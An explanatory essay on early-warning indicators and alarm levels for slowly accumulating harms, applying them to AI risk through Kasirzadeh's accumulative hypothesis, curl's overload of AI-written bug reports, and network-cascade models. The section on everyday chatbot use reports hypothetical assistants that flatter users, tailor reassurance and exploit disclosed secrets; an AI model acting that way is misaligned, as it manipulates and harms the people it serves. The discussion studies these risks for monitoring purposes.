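# Early-warning indicators and alarm levels for slowly accumulating disruptions, and their use in monitoring AI

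## The problem of harm that builds up slowly

An early-warning indicator is a quantity that people monitor because they expect it to change before a system breaks down. An alarm level is the value at which they have decided to issue a warning. Ecologists, fisheries scientists and financial regulators use both. They are of particular interest where harm comes from many small disruptions (events that push a system away from its normal working) rather than a single large cause. The system does not fully recover between disruptions, and eventually it breaks down. Some researchers think AI could do serious harm this way, and it is unclear whether anyone would notice in time.

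### A case in which no single event was the problem

The free program curl transfers data over the internet. Its maintainers estimate that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. Anyone who finds a security flaw in curl can report it to a small team, and Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, has long written about these reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. In the five and a half years from April 2019, the team received 477 reports, about seven a month. Most didn't even identify a bug, but the team could usually dismiss a bad report in a few minutes.

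By July 2025, about two reports were arriving each week. Roughly a fifth were "AI slop", plausible-looting text from a language model, and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report at a time is only a nuisance, but eight arrived in one week, which meant 12 to 96 hours of work for a seven-person team, some of whom had perhaps three hours a week available.

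The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to discourage the worst of them. From about March, the reports were detailed and better than ever, Stenberg wrote that May in *The pressure* (2026). They were also arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The flaws people had found in the previous few years were all of low or medium severity, and every real one led to a fix. Each report was now welcome, but there were still too many of them. Stenberg wrote that "the backlog just grows" unless the team clears reports about as fast as they come in.

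In July 2026 the team closed its intake for a month, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), the team felt relief within days, and the queue of ordinary bug reports and code changes grew during the break but soon shrank back to its normal size. The vulnerability reports, however, slowed only briefly. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the key maintainers as overloaded and "brought to the brink", and announced that from October 26 reports of low and medium severity would go to a public tracker, where outsiders could help.

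The load, meaning the total of past disruptions from which a system has not yet recovered, grew in this case. It included unanswered reports and tired people. The load fell quickly once the pressure stopped, so the case is evidence of build-up but not of irreversible collapse.

A rule applied to each report separately would never have required the team to stop. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, finds the same problem with the precautionary principle, which says, very roughly, that a decision-maker should not choose policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* she applies it to AI. Each decision to develop or deploy one more system adds very little risk and a good deal of value, so the principle permits it and may even require it, although the decisions together may call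 for caution. The principle does not settle whether to assess the decisions individually or together. Even a decision-maker who suspects that the threshold for serious harm is near will find it vague, and one more deployment will not seem to make a difference, so an alarm for this kind of harm has to be based on the total.

### The vocabulary of systems and warnings

A complex system, such as the banking system, consists of many connected parts that affect one another, so the whole behaves in ways that no single part explains. A subsystem is a part that is itself a system, such as the market in which banks lend to each other. Resilience is the size of the shock that a system can absorb and still return to its former state. For instance, a bank with ample cash survives a rush of withdrawals that would close a bank with little. An incident is a disruption or harm that somebody has observed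 and recorded. Many disruptions never become incidents. For example, no database is likely to record the evening a volunteer wastes on a worthless bug report.

An invented example illustrates the terms used for warnings. A team counts its open reports every Monday, and over five weeks the counts are 5, 10, 12, 15 and 30. At the end of the weeks that began with 12 and 30 open reports, the team gave up and closed its intake. The other three weeks ended normally.

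| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A measured quantity that is supposed to change before a critical threshold or other breakdown | The Monday count |
| Miss | A breakdown with no warning before it | With the alarm level at 20, the week of 12 |
| False alarm | A warning with no breakdown after it | With the alarm level at 11, the week of 15 |
| Lead time | The time between a warning and the event it warns of | Four days, if the alarm sounds on Monday and the team gives up on Friday |
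| AUC | The chance that the indicator ranks a random dangerous case above a random safe one | 5/6, or about 0.83 |

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the share of pairs, each made of one dangerous week and one safe week, in which the dangerous week has the higher count. Two dangerous weeks and three safe ones make six pairs, and the dangerous week has the higher count in all of them except the pair of 12 and 15. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1, and guessing would give about 0.5. The AUC stays the same wherever the team sets its alarm level, but the numbers of false alarms and misses change, and in this example no level avoids both. A level of 11 catches both dangerous weeks but causes one false alarm, while a level of 20 causes no false alarms but misses one dangerous week. Which is better depends on how harmful a needless pause is compared with a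 collapse, and the team can't work that out from the counts.

### Critical thresholds and alarm levels

A critical threshold is the point at which a small further change moves a system into a different state that is hard to reverse. The threshold is a property of the system, whether or not anyone has found it, while an alarm level is a value that people choose.

The best-known statement of this difference comes from environmental science. *Planetary boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) proposed limits within which humanity could expect to operate safely. An article reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Planetary Boundaries* gives the example of the North Atlantic, where ocean circulation can switch suddenly once the inflow of fresh water reaches a critical level. That switch is part of the Earth system and would exist without humans, whereas a boundary is "a subjective judgment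 by humanity" about how close to come. When the proposal appeared in *Nature*, an accompanying editorial, quoted in Discover, called most of the exact boundary values arbitrary. That is a fair complaint about an alarm level, which people choose, but it would make no sense about a critical threshold, which exists whether or not people estimate it correctly.

Since the two are different kinds of thing, either can exist without the other.

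| | People have set an alarm level | People have set no alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| **A critical threshold exists, or probably does** | Fish stocks under scientific management | Bank reserves before the 2008 financial crisis |
| **No critical threshold is known** | The 72-hour rule for answering some vulnerability reports | The closing of curl's intake in July 2026 |

Fisheries science has separate names for the level below which a stock may not easily recover and the level that triggers action. *Acronyms and terminology* (2012), from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), lists Blim, a limit for the mass of fish old enough to spawn, and Btrigger, the value of that mass that triggers a specific management action. Blim is also an estimate, and evidence is needed to establish whether a given stock has a point beyond which recovery is difficult. How closely the trigger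 should follow from the judgement about the stock is also disputed. An ICES workshop on reference points discussed a proposal to treat them independently and reached no consensus.

Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. For a long time this did no visible harm, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures never prompted stricter rules. Then reserves fell past a tipping point and the system was no longer robust. According to Vredenburgh, nobody had noticed or corrected the loss of resilience. Stress testing, in which central banks work out how a sudden shock would affect banks, became an important tool only after the crisis.

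The lower row of the table does not require a collapse. Under the rules for organisations that assign public identifiers to software flaws, curl's maintainers must respond to some critical reports within 72 hours, or a higher body may step in and assign the identifier. People chose that limit, probably sensibly, but nothing changes in the software when it passes. The July closure was not based on a set limit. Stenberg attributed it to months of heavy pressure and the need for rest. A backlog grows when reports arrive faster than the team can clear them and shrinks when they arrive more slowly, so the point where it starts to grow is reversible and not a critical threshold. The quick relief in July suggests that the maintainers' exhaustion was reversible too, at least at that stage.

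Terms vary between fields. The General Fisheries Commission for the Mediterranean (GFCM, 2014), for example, calls an alarm level a "threshold reference point", a value placed ahead of the limit to "serve as a red flag". Terms also vary in the literature on AI.

### Two hypotheses about catastrophe from AI

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University gave the idea of slow build-up its most explicit form for AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), a January 2024 preprint that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025. The paper discusses existential risks, which are possible outcomes in which humanity dies out or suffers an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. Her accumulative hypothesis holds that such risks from AI arise as "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" build up over time and gradually weaken the resilience of the whole system "until a triggering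 event causes unrecoverable collapse".

Under this hypothesis, a shock that a healthy society would have withstood may bring down one whose markets, democratic institutions and social trust have already weakened, so the size of the last event is little guide to the cause. The decline also doesn't have to be steady. Kasirzadeh draws it as a zigzag, with temporary recoveries within a trend towards fragility. A month of calm like curl's July would fit that pattern as well as it would fit real recovery, which makes it hard to interpret at the time.

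She contrasts the accumulative hypothesis with the decisive hypothesis, which she regards as the conventional view. In that view, the danger is that a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently cripples it. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. In such a scenario, a single source quickly affects nearly every subsystem. On the accumulative path, many AI systems each disturb a few subsystems, the disturbances amplify one another, and the capacity for self-correction declines.

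Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative view with systems analysis, comparisons to climate change and the build-up of nuclear weapons, and a thought experiment set in 2040. These make the path conceivable but do not show how probable it is, and she calls for computer simulations to substantiate it. She may well be right that there is "no inherent reason" to think it less plausible than the decisive view, but a lack of reasons to rank two hypotheses is not evidence for either.

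The word "unrecoverable" needs the most evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even civilisation-scale harm is not existential if people survive, keep or can restore enough of their civilisation's capacity, and can still direct their own affairs. The claim that AI could cause severe disruption is therefore weaker than the claim that it could end or permanently ruin humanity. Kasirzadeh allows for a milder reading of her own view, as a hypothesis about catastrophic risk, and that reading is enough for monitoring, because a regulator would want to know about an approaching collapse whether or not anyone could recover from it.

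Other authors share the worry about gradual harm without committing to all of Kasirzadeh's causal story. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that disruptions from AI may come as a cascade of harms rather than as distinct events. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) looks at the repeated, everyday use of conversational AI and argues that gradual development makes such risks harder to recognise and attribute. Both papers argue about where to direct attention, and neither measures a build-up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups Kasirzadeh's hypothesis with accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence over society step by step. The grouping is reasonable, but the two differ in a way that matters for choosing indicators. Her scenario ends in a sudden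 collapse, while a slow loss of influence need not involve any sudden change, so an indicator designed to detect an approaching jump might never give a warning.

### What monitoring would have to do

Kasirzadeh wants monitoring to track individual AI incidents and also "their cumulative effects and interactions across different subsystems", and to establish clear thresholds that signal when accumulating disruptions are approaching dangerous levels. In the terms used above, these thresholds are alarm levels. Elsewhere in her paper, though, a critical threshold is a tipping point, at which a small disturbance can set off rapid change in the whole system. One footnote conflates the two when it describes "setting a critical threshold" by means of risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating. Experts can agree on an estimate of where a tipping point lies, or on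 how far short of it the alarm should sound, but they cannot set the tipping point itself by consensus. The estimate and the alarm level are separate decisions, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. The footnote leaves the evaluation of such thresholds to other work.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges a larger gap in another footnote, where she lists as an open question which early-warning signals might show that a system is nearing the point where negative feedback (the processes that pull a system back towards its normal state) can no longer contain an escalating process. She adds that it is also uncertain how different feedback loops interact, and that any model of them would need to be checked against historical data and controlled experiments. Her reply to critics who think the tracking impossible and her proposal for a network of monitoring bodies both depend on monitoring that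 can detect such signals. Without a signal, those bodies could record incidents for years and still have no grounds for judging that one month was meaningfully worse than the last.

Slowly accumulating harm raises three questions for monitoring. The first is which disruptions have effects that accumulate, and how those effects combine across subsystems. The second is whether any measurable quantity changes reliably before a critical threshold, and early enough for people to act. The third is when the alarm should sound, given that reducing misses usually means more false alarms.

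## How separate disruptions add up

Suppose a hospital's incident log for one week has two entries, one for a failure of the online booking system and one for a failure of the phone lines. At least four different sequences of events could have led to those entries, and the hospital would have reason to respond differently to each.

| How the disruptions combine | What happened | What a monitor must record |
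|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | Two unrelated faults cost the staff an hour each, so two hours in all | The cost of each event |
| Amplification: one makes the next worse | The booking failure left a backlog, so a phone fault that normally costs an hour cost three | The state of the hospital when each event began, and what similar events cost at quiet times |
| Cascade: one causes the next | Patients who could not book online all rang at once, and the phone lines failed under the calls | Start times, and what each system needs in order to keep working |
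| Common cause: several share a source | Both systems ran in the same data centre, which lost power | The suppliers, software and sites behind each system |

Every row has an incident count of two, so telling the rows apart requires recording facts about the hospital as well as the failures, such as the size of the backlog and the location of the servers.

Cascades and common causes are especially easy to confuse. Start times help, because a cause has to come before its effect, but a power cut can also stop two systems hours apart if one of them has a battery. Distance helps even less. When a line in a power grid fails, current shifts onto parallel routes, and Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* that the next part to fail may be hundreds of miles away. A cascade differs from a common cause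 in that the phones would not have failed if the booking system had kept working. A spare booking server would therefore have prevented the phone failure in the cascade but not in the power cut.

A common cause also changes how often failures coincide. If three systems each fail in one month out of a hundred, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same month about once in a million months. If every failure comes from one shared supplier, all three fail together once in a hundred months. Each system's record looks the same in both cases, which is a concern wherever many organisations rely on similar language models.

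A cascade can die out instead of growing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the "order" of a risk and its "linearity" as separate dimensions. If automation causes mass unemployment, political instability in response is a second-order effect. Linearity concerns whether the path there involves feedback loops or disproportionate effects. Simple arithmetic shows why the distinction is useful. If each failure causes half a further failure on average, one initial failure leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 failures in total. At 0.8 the total is 5, and at 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit. So a monitor who has established that one failure caused another still needs to know how many further failures a typical one causes.

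### Why a steady incident count can mislead

How much damage builds up also depends on how fast the system recovers. The simplest model, which is only an illustration, treats all disruptions as equal and lets a fixed share of the load clear each month:

next month's load = (1 − r) × this month's load + n

Here n is the number of new disruptions per month, and r, the recovery rate, is the share of the existing load from which the system recovers each month. The load stops changing when recoveries equal new disruptions (r × load = n), so it settles at n/r. With n = 10 and r = 0.5, the load settles at 20.

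If the recovery rate then falls to 0.2, perhaps because experienced staff have left, the load rises from 20 to 26 in the first month, then to 30.8 and 34.6, and eventually settles at 50. Ten new incidents still arrive each month, so a monitor who only counts incidents will miss the drop in recovery, even though the load has more than doubled.

Counting resolved incidents as well would help, but only for a while. The number resolved drops clearly in the first month after the change, from ten to four. It then climbs again because the system is resolving a smaller share of a growing load. After a year it is back to almost ten a month, and someone who first looked at the figures then would see nothing wrong.

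The change does show up in the number of unresolved disruptions (the load) and in how long a typical disruption lasts, which in this model is 1/r months, or two months before the change and five after it. The load alone doesn't identify the cause, since 25 new disruptions a month at the old recovery rate would also produce a load of 50. A monitor therefore needs to track arrivals and either the load or the durations.

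Amplification makes the load rise more when recovery slows. Suppose that every unresolved disruption adds a tenth of a unit to the damage done by the month's new ones. The load then settles at n/(r − 0.1). With a recovery rate of 0.5 this gives 25, only slightly more than without amplification, but with a rate of 0.2 it gives 100. There are still ten incidents a month, but each does more damage.

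In the basic model the load always settles, and it shrinks again whenever fewer disruptions arrive, so there is no critical threshold. A threshold can exist if recovery itself fails under load. The model is also easier to apply to systems where recovery can be observed. A software team can see when a bug report is closed, but no one records when the public has recovered from a false news story, so for harms of that kind r may be harder to measure than n.

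### Cascades between dependent networks

On 28 September 2003, a felled tree knocked out a power line from Switzerland to Italy and started a series of failures that left 56 million people without power, according to Scienceline's *Catastrophic cascades* (2011). In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues use this blackout to illustrate a cascade between two systems. When power stations shut down, parts of the communication network used to control them lost electricity, which caused more stations to fail.

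Their model, published in *Nature*, has two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes (points such as power stations or servers). Random links connect the nodes within each network. Every node in A also depends on exactly one node in B and vice versa, so if either partner fails, the other does too. The cascade then runs in stages:

1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
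2. The loss of these nodes breaks A into clusters. Only the giant cluster, which spans the network, keeps working, and every node outside it fails.
3. The partners of those nodes fail in B, which breaks B into clusters in turn.
4. The damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

The mathematics shows why the pair behaves so differently from one network. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node within a network, and m the share still working at the end. For the simplest random networks, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to have a link, the equations come down to:

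- one network alone: m = p(1 − e^(−km))
- two dependent networks: m = p(1 − e^(−km))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. It is squared for the pair because a node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. If k = 4 and only 5% of nodes still work, about 18% of nodes would have a link to the cluster in one network, but only about 3% would have one in both. A small cluster can therefore sustain itself in a single network but dies out in the pair.

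As a result, the pair collapses suddenly. With four links per node (k = 4), a random loss of 38% of the nodes leaves about 55% working in a single network and about 37% in the pair. At a loss of 39%, about 54% of the single network still works, but none of the pair does. The pair needs p, the fraction of nodes left after the initial loss, to be at least 2.4554/k, or about 0.61. The single network would shrink steadily but keep working until it had lost three quarters of its nodes.

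A single network with a few well-connected hubs and many poorly connected nodes withstands random failures well. Buldyrev and colleagues found that this structure makes dependent networks more vulnerable to such failures, because a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

The jump is exact only for infinitely large networks. In the 2009 preprint by Buldyrev and colleagues, finite networks have a range of damage within which some collapse and others survive, and the range narrows as the networks grow. Near the threshold, even somebody who knew the formula could give only a probability of collapse. A collapse in progress can also be misleading. In the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), who include Buldyrev, describe a plateau near the threshold, during which the working part of the network shrinks very slowly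 before the losses accelerate. They see the plateau as an opportunity to stop the cascade with few resources, which is fair if somebody recognises it.

Valdez and colleagues write that the model can't be applied directly to a power grid and its control system, and that the 2010 paper mentioned these only as an illustration. A grid doesn't need one giant cluster, since its operators can split it into islands that keep running, which may stop a cascade. The model's one-to-one dependence is also extreme, since a control centre may have batteries. In random networks, collapse becomes gradual once the share of dependent nodes is low enough. But in models that place the nodes on a two-dimensional lattice and let them depend on distant partners, any share of dependent nodes makes collapse abrupt. The model also assumes that collapse is permanent. In models where failed nodes can recover, a small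 system may switch back and forth between a mostly working and a mostly failed state.

Dependence doesn't always make systems more fragile. Korkali and colleagues simulated the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, and varied the share of nodes connected to a communication network. In a version of Buldyrev's model, the grid was most robust with no connections. The researchers then modelled the flow of power and had the communication network report overloaded lines and help operators reduce supply or demand. More connections now made the grid more robust, even when power failures could disable some communication nodes. Connections did harm only in the most pessimistic version of this power-flow model, where losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and consumers at its site. These are simulations too, but they include a benefit of connection that Buldyrev's model leaves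 out, so the number of connections between two systems is a poor measure of danger by itself.

Kasirzadeh cites Buldyrev and colleagues for the claim that local failures "can overload other components", but the Buldyrev model has no loads or capacities, and failures in it spread only through dependence. For overloads, a monitor needs to know each part's spare capacity and the order of failures, which Valdez and colleagues note can change the outcome. When failures spread only through dependence, their order makes no difference, and the monitor mainly needs a map of which parts depend on which.

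### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh's MISTER thought experiment about AI contains all four kinds of combination. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In her story, set in 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems add up in the background for years before the crisis begins.

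| Step in the crisis | How it combines | Support in the paper | What someone could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once | Common cause | Assumed | How many grids use the same control software |
| Blackouts set off economic crashes, and markets already unsettled by AI manipulation collapse | Cascade and amplification | Argued by analogy with trading errors and past grid failures | Backup power at banks and payment systems; market volatility |
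| The economic collapse leads to protests and riots | Cascade | Assumed | Unrest after earlier blackouts and crashes |
| Distrust and disinformation hinder efforts to restore order | Lost recovery | Studies cited on manipulation and surveillance, but not on recovery | Trust in surveys; time to restore services after smaller crises |
| Volatile markets and changing rules make AI systems err more, which disrupts healthcare and communications | Amplification, then cascade | Assumed | Error rates of AI systems under unusual conditions |
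| Countries fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars | Cascade | Assumed | Use of crisis agreements and hotlines, at best a rough proxy |

Kasirzadeh gives much better evidence for the separate parts of her story than for the links between them. On surveillance, for example, she cites research on people who censor themselves because somebody might be watching, but the paragraphs that narrate the collapse cite nothing. Some of the background also plays no part in the collapse. She lists AI-designed pathogens among the insecurity threats, but nobody releases one during the crisis, and rights infringement returns only in a closing list of things that have gone wrong.

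The choice of trigger is a more serious difficulty. According to the accumulative hypothesis, a modest shock can bring down a society that has become fragile. But a coordinated attack that blacks out three continents is a large shock that might devastate a healthy society too. Kasirzadeh presents the attack as the culmination of years of worsening cybersecurity, so accumulation helps explain how it became possible. Still, the story would test her hypothesis better if it compared the same attack on two societies, one with the damaged trust and unstable markets of her 2040 and one without them. Accumulated weakness would account only for the difference between the outcomes.

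A long sequence of steps is also less likely than any single step in it. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of following the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have about a 26% chance. The 80% figure is invented, and deep distrust could make several steps more likely at once. A low probability would count against this particular story rather than the hypothesis, since other routes might lead to a similar end.

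Kasirzadeh replies to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, a regional crisis that soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is good evidence that disruptions can spread worldwide, but not that the damage is permanent, and the Polish grid simulations suggest that connections may also help to contain a failure. The fourth row of the table may be the best place to start measuring, because services often fail and recover. Researchers could test that one link without waiting for a catastrophe by checking whether places with less public trust take longer to recover from comparable floods or power cuts.

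### Accumulation in everyday use of AI

Harm might also build up in one person's conversations with a chatbot, without any attack or blackout. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, a position paper by Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu of Arizona State University, defines accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of interactions between users and AI. A user may find an answer more credible after seeing it many times. The order of two harmless messages can matter, because a request for personal information is more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. A mistaken assumption may persist in the assistant's memory and affect later sessions, and each reply may influence what the user asks next.

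Much of this fits the kinds of combination described above. The effect of ordering is a form of amplification, and persistence resembles a low recovery rate. The definition doesn't mention common causes, but the paper describes something close to one, where institutions repeatedly rely on similar AI recommendations and so strengthen the same bias across many decisions.

Li, Jiang and Liu imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers increasingly tailored reassurance, which may make alternatives harder to consider. They call this an illustrative risk scenario, not evidence that the pattern occurs in every system. They also describe a longer chain, in which flattery encourages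 a user to disclose secrets that the system later exploits, but only as a possible mechanism to test.

The position paper cites human studies with mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of interaction with a sycophantic AI (one that agrees with users too readily) affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the extra use may not have been the cause, because people who were already lonely might talk to chatbots more.

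To tell these explanations apart, a study would need to measure people before they start using the assistant, follow them for long enough, and vary one feature at a time, such as whether the assistant remembers earlier sessions. Researchers could use simulated users to test whether an assistant keeps endorsing the same story, but not whether a person becomes more isolated as a result. Monitoring outside a study would be harder still, because the relevant record is the history of a person's private conversations. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that a safety measure that collects more of that history than it needs could itself create a risk.

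## What a critical threshold is and how one is found

A critical threshold can exist when a heavy load reduces a system's ability to recover. Tired people make mistakes that they then have to fix, and a long queue takes time to sort, so past some point the system may clear less work as its load grows.

### A model of overloaded recovery

An invented response team illustrates how this works. Let S be the team's load and n the new work that arrives each month, and suppose that the load changes at the rate

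n − 2S/(1 + S²)

The second term is the work the team clears. At first, the team clears more as the load grows, since everybody has something to do. Clearing peaks at 1 unit a month when the load is 1. Beyond that, the team clears less, with 0.8 units a month at a load of 2 and 0.38 at a load of 5.

The load stops changing when the team clears exactly what arrives. For n below 1 this happens at two loads:

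S = (1 ± √(1 − n²))/n

With n = 0.8 they are 0.5 and 2.0. The lower one is stable because if the load rises a little above 0.5, the team clears more than arrives and the load falls back. The upper one is a tipping load. Just below 2.0 the team still catches up, but just above it the team clears less than arrives and the load grows without limit.

| New work per month (n) | Stable load | Tipping load | Shock needed for collapse |
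|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| 1 | The two merge at 1.00 | The two merge at 1.00 | Any |

The last column is the team's resilience. As n rises from 0.8 to 0.96, the stable load goes up by only 0.25, but the shock needed to cause collapse shrinks from 1.5 to 0.58. Someone watching only the load would see a slightly busier team and miss that it had lost about 60% of its resilience.

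At n = 1 the two steady loads merge, and above that no steady load exists, so the critical threshold for new work is 1. A change in the number or stability of a system's steady states is called a bifurcation. This type, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear, is called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation.

Crossing the threshold doesn't cause immediate collapse. If n rises from 0.96 to 1.05, the load takes about 14 months to climb from 0.75 to 2.0, and a manager who cuts n back to 0.8 within that time saves the team. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that an ecosystem can survive a brief overshoot if conditions improve quickly enough compared with how fast the ecosystem changes.

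The longer the team waits to reduce new work, the further it has to reduce it. Once the load has reached 5, the team clears only 0.38 units a month, so returning to n = 0.8 no longer brings the load down. New work would have to fall below 0.38, and at a load of 10 it would have to fall below 0.20. This is hysteresis, in which the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

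The runaway load is unrealistic, since people eventually give up waiting. If 5% of the load lapsed each month, the team would collapse when n rose past about 1.05 and recover only when n fell below about 0.62. At n = 0.8, the team could be coping with a load of about 0.5 or overwhelmed by a load of about 13, depending on its past.

In this model, however, a complete stop lets even an overwhelmed team recover. The quick relief during curl's July break is therefore not evidence for or against the project having a critical threshold.

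### Slow change, noise, speed and shocks

Slowly crossing a bifurcation is one of several ways a system can collapse. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) distinguished it from transitions caused by noise and by how fast conditions change, and later work added transitions caused by a single shock.

| Cause | How it could overwhelm the response team |
|---|---|
| Slow change past a bifurcation | New work creeps up past 1 a month |
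| Noise | New work averages 0.96, but a run of bad weeks carries the load from 0.75 past 1.33 |
| Change that is too fast | Work grows faster than the team can hire, although the team could have handled the same growth over several years |
| A single large shock | New work stays at 0.8, but one event adds more than 1.5 to the load |

Noise and slow change usually act together. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, note that as conditions worsen, random fluctuations often tip a system before it reaches the bifurcation. The table of loads shows why, since a much smaller push is enough at n = 0.96 than at 0.8. Noise can also tip a system on its own, and *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) gives the abrupt warmings of the last ice age as an example.

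To show the effect of speed, the model has to let the team's capacity grow. Suppose the team hires until new work is 80% of capacity, and work then rises by half. If the rise takes many years, hiring keeps up and the load stays near 0.5. If it happens overnight, new work starts at 120% of capacity. The team then survives if hiring closes 10% of the staffing gap each month, but collapses if hiring closes only 5%. A stable state exists at the new level of work in both cases, but the slower-hiring team doesn't reach it in time. So even if a regulator has shown that the final level of some pressure is safe, getting there too quickly can still cause a collapse.

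Fast change can also postpone a transition, as *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) points out. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018) found a bifurcation, noise and a delay caused by the speed of change together in one transition in a small laboratory combustor. Because of such a delay, a system may look healthy to a monitor for a while after conditions have become unsustainable.

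Hastings and colleagues give the example of a single shock from a large object that hit the Earth about 65 million years ago and caused a mass extinction. They add that several shocks can together tip a system that none could tip alone, if each arrives before the system has recovered from the last. Suppose the response team has n = 0.8 and suffers two shocks of 1.0 each. The first raises its load from 0.5 to 1.5, well short of 2.0, and the load then takes about three months to fall to 1.0. A second shock within those three months causes collapse, but one that arrives four months after the first does not. An incident log that recorded only the size of each event would not distinguish these two cases.

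### Smooth decline and blurred thresholds

Many systems get steadily worse as pressure increases. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* gives the example of insects that kill half the trees in a patch of forest, which researchers would expect to reduce plant growth there by about half. Other ecosystems absorb a great deal of damage with little loss of function and then respond sharply. Only the sharp response involves a threshold, but smooth decline isn't safer, because even the smallest amount of pressure does some harm.

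A threshold can also be a zone. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* defines ecological thresholds as points or zones of relatively rapid change. This can happen because the parts of a system differ. In *Predicting tipping points* (2026), the climate physicist Johannes Lohmann describes simulations of the Greenland ice sheet with four possible stable states, including some in which only the northern or southern part has collapsed. Total ice loss could then come in steps, each with its own threshold.

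A threshold is even less exact when a system's normal state fluctuates chaotically. Hastings and colleagues explain that whether such a system tips may depend on its state when the pressure arrives. The best description is then a probability of tipping at each level of pressure, and an alarm tied to one exact value would imply more precision than the system allows.

### Five ways to locate a threshold

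**Past collapses** are the most direct evidence. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes testing whether a method could have predicted an ancient climate transition from data recorded before it. In one case, sediment cores from the tropical Pacific gave a very good prediction of the end of a "greenhouse" climate about 34 million years ago. This approach needs records from before several comparable collapses. Even then, *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos* (2010) warns that past climate transitions happened under different conditions, and that human pressure on the climate generally builds faster.

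No such records exist for a collapse that has never happened. Lohmann calls human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem, because researchers can't check their methods on earlier cases as they can with earthquakes or market crashes. He concludes that a very strong theory should come first.

**A mechanistic model** can supply that theory if researchers know the important processes and how they behave under stress. Researchers often can't learn how the processes behave under stress from ordinary records. Suppose the response team has never had more than 0.6 units of new work a month, so its load S has never exceeded 0.33. Two formulas for the work it clears, 2S/(1 + S²) and 6S/(3 + S), differ by less than 3% over that range, so years of good data from quiet times would barely help to choose between them. But under the first formula the team collapses when the new work a month,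 n, passes 1, and under the second it copes with any n below 6.

Climate models have a similar weakness. Lohmann reports that sophisticated simulations show a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, but that other processes, such as meltwater from Antarctica and warming of the Indian Ocean, may stabilise it. Lohmann adds that the models may represent some of the competing processes poorly.

**Experiments** avoid this problem by pushing a system until it breaks, so they are limited to systems that researchers can acceptably break. Combustors are one example, and *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026) studied collapse after a single abrupt disturbance in a laboratory system where heat and sound interact. A government could likewise overload a call centre during an exercise, but it can't deliberately ruin public trust in the courts to see when people stop obeying them. Tests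 on one part also leave out the dependence between parts, which caused the sudden collapse in Buldyrev and colleagues' model of linked networks.

**Tests of feedback structure** look for a loop that would keep a system in its damaged state. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes the classic case, a shallow lake that can stay either clear or murky. Plants help keep the water clear by holding the sediment in place. If the water turns murky, plants get too little light to grow, so waves and fish stir up the bare sediment and keep the water murky.

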